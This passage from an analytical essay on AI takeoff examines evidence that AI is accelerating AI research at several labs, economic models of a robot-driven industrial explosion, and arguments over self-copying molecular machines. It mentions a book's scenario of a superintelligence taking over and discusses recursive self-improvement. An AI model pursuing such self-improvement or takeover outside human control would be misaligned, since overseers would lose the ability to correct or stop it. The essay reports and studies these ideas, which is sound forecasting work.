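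Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the gain below a factor of two. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far.

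### How much of the doubling came from chips

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first sped up.

Training is only one use of chips, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also want more computing power for experiments, because they have more ideas to test. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company increases its research computing K-fold as well. In Greenblatt's formula,

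K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

so labor supplies 55% of the acceleration, on a logarithmic scale, and chips supply 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, that split credits AI itself with 44% and the extra chips with 36%. Without those chips or the other causes, progress would have been about 2^0.44, or 1.36 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic could easily get the extra chips. If chips were scarce, or if the company had to take them from paying customers, it would have added fewer, and AI's own share would be nearer to METR's estimate. It is also fair to explain what happened at Anthropic by crediting AI with the chips, since the company would have had less reason to buy them otherwise. But a software intelligence explosion has to work on a fixed stock of chips, so the smaller figure is the relevant one.

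### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from its ability to predict text, and that later techniques mostly harness it. A base model, which is a language model before any post-training, assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure in safety standards.

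overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

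Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out one internal model. The loss, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. At the new pace, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range that OpenAI considers transformative.

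Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI research is going seven times as fast, partly because the earlier period was unusually slow for pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer, neither of which this measure captures. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

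OpenAI had also made fast progress before AI could help much. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out no more than about a year apart, so the pace was at least half that of 2026. Some of the recent acceleration could therefore come from OpenAI focusing on pretraining again, or from larger training runs, since more computing power also reduces loss.

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected its measurements for this. The newer method fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, the measurements would understate the early improvement and overstate the later acceleration. The test set is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

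### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was more cautious. The company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

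A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without some new source of labor, and AI could be keeping it steady. The index might also have sped up after October. AI wrote most of the new code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only Anthropic's index clearly accelerated, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

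### An earlier acceleration, with a different cause

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI agents did much research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures of AI ability. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results.

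Three of the four measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fit the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for older models. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for those conditions. The three that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

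METR's finding about Anthropic is harder to interpret because the two periods it compares contain different mixes of models. The earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes both older models and reasoning models, while the later one probably includes only reasoning models. Progress could look faster in the later period only because it leaves out the older models, which improved more slowly. However, the jump when reasoning models arrived raises the average pace of the earlier period, which makes any later speedup look smaller. The two effects may roughly cancel, but nobody has published an estimate.

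Counting discoveries would avoid the problem of companies training for the tests. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records in August to see whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. New algorithms are the most relevant of these to the feedback loop. But such counts also rise when people spend more on searching.

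### A faster pace or a rising one

AI can speed up research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. If Anthropic's researchers became twice as fast and stayed that way, its models would improve at a faster but steady rate. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the rate would keep rising, which requires an r above 1 if the stock of chips is fixed.

The published data are consistent with both a single permanent speed-up and the first months of an explosion. METR compared the average pace in two periods, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted one straight line before February 2026 and another after it. Epoch AI's best fit was also two straight lines, although several accelerating curves fit almost as well.

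Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in that time. But Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports to estimate gains in research productivity, and these were still well short of what a loop of AI speeding up AI research would need.

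Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that growth makes total research input 1.6 times as large each year, without any help from AI. So progress could keep speeding up for a while even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it would then slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Another year of data would help show whether the gain was a one-time event or is compounding. Anthropic's index should keep rising at about 1.9 times the old rate if the gain was a one-time event, or at nearly four times the old rate if gains compound and the pace doubles again. METR could credit the difference to software only if it knew how much computing power Anthropic had added for experiments, and if the tests were hard enough that the new models still made mistakes.

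## Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow

Even after a rapid software explosion, the leading company or country would have the same mines, power stations and factories as before. Building more factories wouldn't help much, because they would need workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots that could do all physical work, including making more robots, would remove that limit. Physical output could then grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves.

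In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar, both of Forethought, estimated how fast such an industrial explosion would be. In 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy), built a much more detailed model. Both estimates imply that, with today's production methods, the automated economy would double roughly every year when the expansion is well under way. World output now grows at about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double.

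### AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first gains to come before robots can replace manual workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they imagine workers carrying cameras and microphones, so that AI can follow what each person does and give advice in real time. AI could also improve how whole factories run and coordinate many people on one complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough factors:

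2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The first factor comes from studies in which the best workers at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is the gap between top firms and average ones, and the third comes from assuming that many office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their old work. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that output could rise tenfold within a few years.

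That looks optimistic. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment or more valuable products, which advice to workers can't reproduce. Extra workers also need machines to work with. The growth rates in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) imply that running plants every hour of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from new equipment or from much faster ways of using existing equipment.

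### How long factories take to produce their own value

In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots replace the manual workers too. Growth then depends on how long factories and machines take to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time ≈ value of the capital / value added per year

For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar divide $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of value added to get about 2.1 years. Their page has "billion" in place of "trillion", but official figures show that they must mean trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data put manufacturing value added that year at $2.68 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official capital figures, lists $579 billion of fixed assets for hotels and other accommodation alone, far more than $5.4 billion.

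The division leaves out compounding. New factories start producing before the first doubling is complete, so capital that adds 48% of its own value each year doubles in about 1.4 years. On the other hand, the division also leaves out wear and the cost of labor. Davidson and Hadshar put labor at very roughly half of production costs. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series, manufacturing pay excluding benefits was $1.02 trillion in 2022, or 38% of the sector's value added.

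Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than pay for the robots. They also guess that superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

As a check, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and finishing those in weeks would be extremely expensive. After allowing for this and for cheap AI labor, they again get a doubling time of about a year. In their appendix, they are more cautious about the real world and expect the first doublings to take "a few years".

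Both calculations are crude. The first treats everything that factories make as if it could go into new factories, although much of it is food, clothing and other consumer goods. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, which Binder's model includes.

### A two-sector economy

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is now called the Von Neumann growth rate.

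A tiny economy that makes only steel and machines shows how the calculation works. Robots count as machines, so there are no workers to pay.

- A machine in a steel mill makes 3 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine works makes 1.5 new machines a year.
- Each new machine contains 4 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To produce one machine a year, this economy needs two-thirds of a machine in the machine works and four-thirds of a machine in the steel mills. Every two machines can therefore make one new machine a year, for gross growth of 50%. Subtracting wear gives

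growth rate = 1 / (2/3 + 4/3) − 0.1 = 0.4 a year

With continuous compounding, the number of machines doubles every ln 2 / 0.4 ≈ 1.7 years.

If the ore gets worse and each tonne of steel takes twice as many machines, making one new machine a year requires 3.3 machines rather than two, and the growth rate halves to 0.2. If instead all machines run twice as many hours without wearing out sooner, the growth rate more than doubles, to 0.9.

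Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries, using American data from 2017:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann growth rate is the only value of g at which every industry has positive output and nothing is left over.

### From free labor to a realistic economy

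Binder starts with labor that costs nothing and then adds one complication at a time. The table gives the doubling time of output in months. "Emergency use" means staffing every plant around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance. "Continuous use" allows no pauses, which Binder treats as a theoretical maximum. An economy of robots would probably fall between the two.

| Complication added | Current use | Emergency use | Continuous use |
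|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New capital takes time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

With delays included, output doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in nine months at continuous use. Including consumption as well lengthens these doubling times to 2.2 years and 1.2 years, respectively.

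Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. If it does $30 of work an hour, every hour of the year, it earns about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center. Binder assumes the server can replace 130 workers, based on a central estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would pay for itself in under three weeks.

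The costs of robots and data centers matter little because robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy and data centers 0.5%. Making both ten times as expensive raises the doubling time at emergency use from 11 to 18 months. This slows growth by about 40%, though Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes the effect as not significant. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain by four orders of magnitude. In a forum reply, Binder (as djbinder) accepts that computing costs a thousand times as high could slow growth substantially, though probably not for long.

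Most metals would not be a great obstacle to growth. Copper has the most constrained supply of the metals that industry uses in bulk, because miners have already worked through the best ore. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder estimates that doubling the economy would lower it to about 0.37%. Mining a tonne of copper would then take 1.4 times as much equipment. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and both iron and aluminum are plentiful.

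Oil is much scarcer. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building a second economy of today's size would use 0.7 to 1 trillion of the remaining barrels, and that reaching five times today's size would take more than all of them. Sustained growth would require other energy sources, but burning coal would be disastrous for the climate.

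An all-electric economy grows more slowly because power plants and batteries are expensive to build. At emergency use and before installation delays, Binder's doubling time is about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, using projected costs for 2030. The table above lists only 12 months at the same stage, which is Binder's figure for solar panels without batteries, and factories that run all night could not rely on those. The table therefore fits the first doubling or two, while oil lasts, better than the later ones. Binder's article says that doubling times in an all-electric economy would be closer to two years than one.

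**Installation delays.** Delays forgo more output when the economy is growing fast. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, output rises almost fivefold in two years, so steel that spends two years in an unfinished factory could have produced a great deal elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Since builders add materials gradually, the average piece waits about half the construction time. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Even if building materials waited two years on average, which means four years of construction, output could still double in about 17 months, before counting the extra cost of mining.

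**Consumption.** Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a patient planner would save:

actual growth = (Von Neumann rate − ρ) / η

The discount rate ρ is how much less people value consumption for each year they wait, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. For example, continuous use gives (0.95 − 0.1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.57.

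These are ordinary assumptions in economic theory, but they imply far more saving than people are used to. Growth of 0.57 where 0.95 is possible requires reinvesting about 60% of net output, which is what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If the owners of an automated economy reinvested just 20% of net output, the economy would take roughly four to six years to double.

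Binder expects competition to keep investment high. Suppose two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces more than twice as much as the other.

The basic result doesn't depend on American data. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where the capital or output figures are unreliable, doubling times range from about a year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany, with the United States at 1.3 years.

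### Why the first doubling takes longest

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow that fast. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery accounts for 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today. Construction accounts for almost 20%, compared with under 5%, and basic metals for 7%, compared with 0.6%.

In the steel-and-machine economy, the fastest growth requires twice as many machines in the mills as in the machine works. Suppose the economy starts with 90 machines in the mills and 10 in the works. The works can make 15 machines a year, but 10 of those replace worn-out ones, so the economy grows by 5% instead of the 40% possible with the best mix. If every new machine went to the works, the economy would reach that mix after about a year, but by then consumers would be getting no steel.

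In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a computer to search for the fastest way to grow from today's economy while keeping consumption of every product at or above its current level. Binder tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy.

| Scenario | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Current use, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
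| Emergency use, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency use, half of output saved, half-year delays | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Emergency use, 30% saved, one-year delays | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Binder estimates that electricity would double in about four years and again in about two more. Machinery and metals would double within months because they start small. Electricity would take longer because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital relative to their output.

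Saving more than about 70% of output makes almost no difference to growth, because the industries that make machinery and buildings can't absorb investment any faster. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts saves a few months at most. Much of the country's $50 trillion in fixed assets is housing, which people are living in and is of little use for making machines.

The time to the first doubling also depends little on how many investors take part. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the automated economy grows so quickly once it exists. A small group could therefore start an industrial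 explosion without the rest of the economy changing much at first.

Recent American factory construction shows how quickly building can expand from a low base, even with human workers. Spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then fell to $219 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series. Higher prices accounted for part of the increase. At its fastest, this spending doubled in about two years. But an industrial explosion would need construction, machinery and power to keep expanding together for much longer.

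### Robots in 2026

Robots are already cheap enough for Binder's argument, but not capable enough. Binder reports that, as of August 2026, the Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized humanoid. Tesla's reported target for the adult-sized Optimus is $20,000. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that producing a humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 in 2025. Binder argues that mass production should bring the cost down to tens of thousands of dollars, because a humanoid contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car.

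In demonstrations, the best robotic systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can control robot arms and fly drones. A robot economy would also have to repair furnaces, wire factories and keep mines running.

Binder thinks that robots are limited by poor control, and that better AI will fix this. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Even clumsy machines can therefore do skilled work if something intelligent controls them. This is good evidence that robots could do a wide range of tasks, but weaker evidence about how fast they would work or how often they would break. Even at a fifth of a person's speed, though, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about seven months.

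Current robot production is tiny compared with what Binder's model requires. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total, and the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

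Binder compares this with Epoch AI's study of the supply chains for humanoid parts. Epoch AI found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and that output of more established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, going from 100,000 robots to 20 million would take six to ten years, so the first four years of Binder's estimate depend on the surge in demand.

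### Tasks left to people

The model assumes that, from the first day, AI and robots can do every job in the industries that matter for growth. These include construction, mining and machine repair, but not services such as medicine and childcare, which people could keep doing without slowing growth. Binder doesn't claim that this level of automation is close, and reports that he failed to automate his own job with current AI.

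Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, everyone whose job disappeared can move to those tasks, and production can grow 20-fold before there is a shortage of workers. By then, AI will probably have learned to do those tasks too.

This works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. Suppose those tasks occupy 5 of every 100 workers, but only 10 in 100 have the skill or can learn it in time. Production can then only double before it stalls. Even if all 100 could do the tasks, production could grow only 20-fold, or just over four doublings. A shortage of a few kinds of skilled worker could therefore hold back an industrial explosion early on, when it still depends on human electricians and engineers to build the first automated plants.

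### Permits and politics

Binder's model leaves out regulation. *The Rise of AI*, an analysis of energy supply, calls the main obstacles to expanding American power supply institutional and regulatory. Waiting for a permit slows growth less than an equally long construction delay if the builder can put off buying materials until the permit arrives, and large companies could apply years in advance. But the number of applications agencies have to process would double every year or two, and local opposition would probably grow as the sites multiplied.

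Binder accepts that rules would slow the build-out but argues that they couldn't stop it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighboring state would take the business, and a country that did without them would soon be much poorer than one that used them. In the Forethought interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder defends annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

The argument from competition is weaker if only a few countries can make the necessary parts, as with advanced chips, because their governments might be able to hold back everyone else. But military fears could push those same governments to move faster, since an automated economy could produce weapons as easily as other goods.

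Binder also considers slow diffusion a minor concern, because a few years of slow adoption are small compared with the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion might happen. But a delay of a few years matters much more for who would lead it, because a rival could catch up in that time.

### Production methods that don't improve

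Binder assumes that factories keep using 2017 methods, with robots replacing people. That makes the estimate conservative in one way, since engineers designed those methods around human workers. Higher production volume would also lower costs.

Davidson and Hadshar try to allow for this. Across the American economy, costs have historically halved with about every three doublings of production, though in most industries a halving has taken between one and ten doublings. If robots and the factories that make them follow the economy-wide pattern and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Production would then be 512 times its starting level after just over five years.

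That pace couldn't continue indefinitely. Using fruit flies and rats as a comparison, Davidson and Hadshar guess that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly through nanotechnology. Long before that, growth would depend on whichever essential product improved most slowly. If robots became cheap but power plants didn't, the need for power plants would still limit growth.

Today's solar panels, for example, may be a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could grow. In a forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant points out that no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year to pay back its cost. Duckweed, a floating plant that also lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Nobody knows how soon AI could bring artificial solar collectors close to that rate.

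### Economists' forecasts of small gains

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimated in 2024 that it would raise US output by only about 1% over a decade. According to Binder, Acemoglu in effect assumes that AI stays at its 2023 level, so his estimate doesn't cover an economy in which robots do all the work. But Binder's calculation gives no reason to expect such an economy soon. Grilo (2026) makes this criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

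Some common objections to explosive growth don't apply to Binder's model. One is that new ideas get harder to find, but the model assumes no new ideas. Growth today depends on them because the workforce is nearly fixed, whereas an economy that manufactures its workers can grow by making more of everything it already makes.

Another objection is that people would soon have all the goods they want. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support at least three doublings of output. After that, growth would depend on wants that are harder to predict, or on rivalry between states and companies.

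A third objection is that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods and take up most of people's spending. This could well happen, but it would affect gross domestic product (GDP) more than the number of factories. Phil Trammell makes the broader point in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that "real GDP is not a quantity." It weights products by their prices, which would change enormously. Factories and robots could double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly. Under Christiano's definition of takeoff speed, which relies on world output, an industrial explosion could then count as slow or not register at all.

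### More factories, more chips, faster AI

An industrial explosion would also provide the computing power that a software explosion may lack. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later and move more slowly at first, because building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

The supply of chips may be easier to expand than the economy as a whole. Data centers make up only 0.5% of Binder's fastest-growing economy, and raising their share to 5% would provide about ten times as much computing power. For the same reason, Binder doubts that chip production would slow growth, but admits to not having studied it in detail. The model of the early years divides the economy into 71 broad industries, so a shortage of chip-making equipment within one of them might not show up. AI companies could get more electricity by outbidding other users for the existing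 supply, without waiting four years for total output to double.

The effect on AI progress could be large even if software can't improve itself fast enough on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose, as Ho and Whitfill did in one of their estimates, that labor supplies a third of the research input and computing power the rest. New chips add to both, since some run experiments and others run AI researchers. If the stock of chips keeps growing at a steady rate, each doubling eventually brings

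r / (1 − r/3)

doublings of software quality, where r is the returns to research effort. With r at 1.26, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision, that is about 2.2 doublings. If the number of chips doubled every year, software would keep doubling about every five and a half months, only a little slower than the recent pace of 4.5 months.

Better chips would add to this. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that continued while the number of chips doubled every year, total computing power would double 1.5 times a year and software would double about every three and a half months.

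Software would still improve at a steady rate in both cases. The rate would rise only if AI also made computing power grow faster, by designing better chips or building chip factories faster. AI could start improving chip designs before robots are ready, because design is office work and existing factories can make many of the new chips. New factories would take longer, but they could restart a software loop that had slowed years earlier for lack of computing power.

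## Yudkowsky's molecular shortcut and the need for physical experiments

Binder's automated economy takes about a year to double because it must build mines, power plants and machine factories as well as robots. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could skip heavy industry by designing molecular machines that copy themselves. The starting number would hardly matter, because forty doublings turn one gram of machinery into about a million tonnes. That takes forty years at one doubling a year, but less than two days at one doubling an hour.

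The one-hour figure comes from *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for the shortcut is that living cells prove such machines are possible, that designing better ones mostly takes thinking, and that existing laboratories could make the first parts.

### Living cells as proof

Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes assemble proteins according to whatever genetic instructions they receive. Proteins can build other materials, such as bone and wood. Self-copying machines that follow instructions therefore already exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask how much a good designer could improve on them.

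Yudkowsky and Soares think molecular machines could be much better than the ones in living things, because evolution can only make small changes that are each useful in themselves. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx, for example, runs down the neck, around the aorta and back up, about fifteen feet in all, because it developed from a nerve that took a direct route in fish. Proteins are also weak, because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines made of much stiffer materials, which would build objects by moving reactive molecules into exactly the right position. Yudkowsky and Soares get their one-hour doubling time from Drexler's calculations, which they consider cautious.

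According to If Anyone Builds It, working out how to build such things "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and testing need not take long. Commercial laboratories already make proteins to order, so nobody would have to build a special factory to begin, and the proteins could serve as tools for making better tools. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their best guess. The takeover scenario in their book doesn't depend on it, since they expect a superintelligence to win without such an overwhelming advantage.

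Biology is good evidence that small machines can copy themselves quickly, but algae can't keep doubling every day for long. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that they often run short of iron, and any machine made largely of a scarce element would have the same problem outside a controlled environment. Some familiar manufacturing methods also don't work at molecular scale. Most 3D printers melt their material, for example, but a molecular machine couldn't keep one spot hot and the next one cool. Cells copy themselves quickly using proteins in water, so they are weaker evidence about machines made of diamond.

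### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

The best-known argument about Drexler's machines took place in a chemistry magazine. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley had argued two years earlier that a machine placing atoms one by one would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms.

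Drexler replied that the designs had no fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes, an assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position. The atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbors without anything holding them.

Smalley responded to the comparison by writing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that no living thing can make crystalline silicon, steel, copper or aluminum. An assembler that needs water could therefore make little more than living things already do. One that works without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries."

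In the third letter, Drexler explained that a molecular factory would contain no enzymes. It would use conveyors and positioning devices under computer control, and most unwanted reactions would never happen because the wrong molecules would never meet. Drexler calculated that, for well-chosen reactions, such a device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without using biological processes.

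Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Controlling the reaction, he said, takes a complicated structure around the molecules, much like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that an assembler could reliably perform more than a very short list of reactions.

Drexler's proposal never included the fingers Smalley described, and Smalley's claim about water seems too strong. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler reported that no scientist had been willing to endorse it. The short list of reactions is a more serious objection. Drexler answered it with calculations, and only experiments could show that the calculations were right. Open Philanthropy later found little consensus on whether anyone could build such machines, or when.

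### Ten months of work on diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led from the early 2000s by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to develop a way to assemble objects from diamond-like carbon. It hoped to be mass-producing parts by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces the project's history.

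As far as titotal could tell, everything the collaboration published was theory or simulation. One paper described simulations of a tool that had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and release them. The better of two designs failed four times out of five, because the carbon tended to stay attached to the tool. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

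Only one laboratory joined the project, that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised Drexler's ideas. Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is so hard to image that they couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. They switched to silicon and flipped a mechanical switch a few atoms in size, but never assembled anything.

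titotal guesses that molecular factories, if they are possible at all, are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. But one team working for ten months is a tiny effort, so we can't infer much from it about what millions of AI researchers could do. titotal's analysis of AI covers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion, which excludes the case Yudkowsky has in mind. The history is more useful as an example of how theory goes wrong, since years of calculations about the best tool were of no use until somebody could see the surface.

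Several readers replied that diamond isn't essential, since an AI could redesign living cells instead. Another reader compared this to insisting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then predicting that it will hit a sandbar after learning that the boilers are sound. The answer was that the prediction had always rested on a clever saboteur, and blowing up the boilers was just one example of what the saboteur might do.

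Yudkowsky had offered diamond machines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If that lower bound looks doubtful, confidence in a molecular shortcut should fall somewhat. Redesigned cells are more plausible because ribosomes already work, but they would have most of the limits Smalley listed. They might grow very fast and still be unable to make a motor or a computer chip.

### The cost of exact simulation

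An AI could avoid many experiments if it could calculate how molecules behave. Physicists have known the governing equation since 1926, but solving it exactly is hopeless for all but the smallest systems. Each electron's behavior depends on where all the others are. With N electrons and K grid points in each of three directions, just writing down the state of the system takes

K^(3N) numbers

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Describing their joint quantum state on a grid with only ten points in each direction takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Every extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so faster chips barely help.

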